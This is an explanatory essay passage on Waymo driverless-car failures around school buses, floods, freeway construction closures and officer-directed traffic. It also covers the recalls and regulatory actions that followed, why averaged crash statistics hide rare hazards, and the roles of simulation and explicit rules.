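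Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The update also made other improvements to how the cars behaved around school buses. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

It did not end the violations. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading students and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the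 Waymo car.

The car handled its uncertainty well by stopping and asking for help, but it failed because the person gave the wrong answer. A small, fixed penalty for abstaining doesn't account for the risk that a reply from someone viewing the scene remotely can turn a safe stop into a dangerous manoeuvre.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update was adequate. Most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools had reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That could mean later changes worked, but a citation requires somebody to record and pursue the violation.

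### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going.

Slowing down was the wrong response here, because a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed. It has to stop before it gets there. Slowing down is often a good way to deal with uncertainty, since it leaves more time to react and makes a collision less severe. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. The recall concerned only higher-speed roads, so the software may have balanced these two dangers badly, though the recall report does not give the cause.

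The car had already detected the water, so more data about what floods look like might not have helped. The language models failed in a similar way on impossible errands, where they often identified the problem but supplied a plan anyway.

On the day of the incident, Waymo began restricting service when and where fast roads were more likely to flood, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. These restrictions can work well if the forecast is right, but they don't make the cars better at handling a flood that nobody predicted.

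### Closed freeway lanes

Human drivers deal with roadworks all the time, but roadworks are difficult for a driverless car because the layout is temporary. A lane that was open yesterday may now contain workers and machinery, separated from traffic only by a row of cones.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases that spring in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo found that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

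Waymo stopped freeway service again and changed the software. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote help available to cars that entered a construction zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

The cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out two events. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving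 in front of that car to slow it down.

The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesperson called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said it had continued despite restrictions and corrections after the May incidents (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It recalled 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November the recall's only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

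The company reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents. With so few cases, the true chance of an injury each time a car enters a closed lane could still be as high as about 24 per cent, by the method behind the 3/n bound. The spring report had 13 entries and the autumn one had 11, but we can't tell whether the June update helped without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period.

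In these cases the main danger came from driving on, but stopping abruptly could also have been dangerous. A car that stops at the last moment on a freeway may cause a crash behind it, and one that stops inside a construction zone may obstruct the workers. The safest response is to recognise the closure early enough to change lanes, because a car that begins its fallback only when it reaches the cones has few good options.

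Waymo issued another recall at the same time, for intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November. People know that an officer hidden behind a truck is still there and may still be directing traffic. *IntPhys 2* found that most video models did badly on a similar rule about hidden objects, but a laboratory test of other models can't explain Waymo's collision.

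### What the average leaves out

Waymo's figure of 82 per cent is based on injury crashes. It would therefore be the same even if the cars had delayed ambulances, passed school buses or entered closed lanes much more often, as long as they hit no one.

Even injuries would hardly show if the situation were rare enough. Suppose that some hazard occurs once every million miles and that the cars injure somebody in one out of ten encounters. In 271 million miles, that would add about 27 injury crashes:

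(1,026 − 185 − 27) / 1,026 ≈ 79 per cent

The cars would still look much safer than human drivers, by almost the same margin, despite doing terribly whenever they met this hazard.

The average still matters. Avoiding 841 injury crashes is a large benefit, and a city that banned the cars because of a few strange failures might end up with more people hurt. But the average measures how the cars perform in their usual conditions. It would be a poor guide to how they would perform in an earthquake, for instance, which could damage roads, cut power and disrupt communications at the same time.

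Shared software also allows a rare fault to affect many cars at once. The August 2025 release affected more than 3,000, whereas a person who misunderstands the law on school buses affects only the car they are driving. Waymo can correct a fault across the fleet just as quickly, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of drivers, but it has to find the fault first. Driving more miles helps reveal faults. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, the cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency reasoned from this and its discussions with Waymo that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

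### Generating rare scenes

Waiting for rare events to happen on the road is slow as well as dangerous. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet a once-in-ten-million-miles event about every five weeks. A simulator could produce a thousand versions of it in that time.

In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model for this purpose, built on Genie 3, an earlier version of the Google DeepMind simulator. Waymo's model generates what a car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would detect in a scene. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, partly by describing what they want in words. They can also test what would have happened if the car had driven differently.

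Simulation is especially useful for checking whether a change has broken something. Engineers could run each new release through hundreds of simulated school-bus stops and check that the car remains stopped every time. This would be similar to Cycorp's nightly tests, and could catch a fault like the one in the August 2025 release before it reached the road.

However, engineers still have to think of a situation, such as a flood, before they can ask a world model to simulate variations of it. Random variation might produce situations nobody anticipated, though most random scenes would probably be either ordinary or impossible. The simulation can also be wrong about the same situations as the driving software, since both learn from data in which rare events are scarce. If simulated cars pass through deep water too easily, training on those scenes could make a real car more likely to drive into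 it.

Some failures involve more than the car and the road. To reproduce what went wrong during the San Francisco power cut, a simulation would have needed to include hundreds of cars, the remote assistants and the queue of requests from the cars to the assistants.

### Driving by explicit rules

Much of what Waymo did after these incidents was close to writing knowledge by hand. People identified a missing exception, a dangerous type of road or a closure that the cars should avoid, then changed a priority, an operating limit or a map. The trained models had not learned these things well enough from more than a hundred million miles of driving.

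AUTO-DISCERN, a system that Gopal Gupta's group at the University of Texas at Dallas described in 2021, takes this much further. Its designers argue that machine learning is the right tool for perceiving the surroundings but that common-sense reasoning should make the driving decisions. They wrote the reasoning in answer set programming, the language of defaults and exceptions that Ishay and Lee later had language models write. A much simplified rule of this kind might be

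go(T) ← green(T), not blocked(T)

which means that the car goes at time T if the light is green and the program can't show that the way is blocked. An engineer can read the rule, see why the car moved, and add an exception for a school bus or an officer's signal.

The designers claim that the decisions will always be correct provided that the model of driving and the inputs are correct. Those conditions cover most of what went wrong in Waymo's incidents. If the cameras fail to detect a row of cones, the program can't show that the way is blocked, so the rule above sends the car into the closed lane. Engineers could instead require proof that the way is clear:

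go(T) ← green(T), clear(T)

Now a missed observation makes the car stop, which is usually safer. But in a power cut there is no green light, so neither rule would let the car move until somebody added a rule for dark signals. And if the program required more certainty than the sensors could provide, the car would stop constantly, perhaps in front of an ambulance. Explicit rules make this choice visible, but somebody still has to judge which mistake is worse in each situation.

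AUTO-DISCERN has no record of driverless miles to compare with Waymo's, so it can't show that rules would have prevented more injuries. Researchers could investigate this by testing a driving system with and without the rules, both on scenes like those in the recalls and on scenes the rule writers had not seen. The unseen scenes are needed because it is easy to write a rule for a known failure, such as a car passing a stopped school bus.
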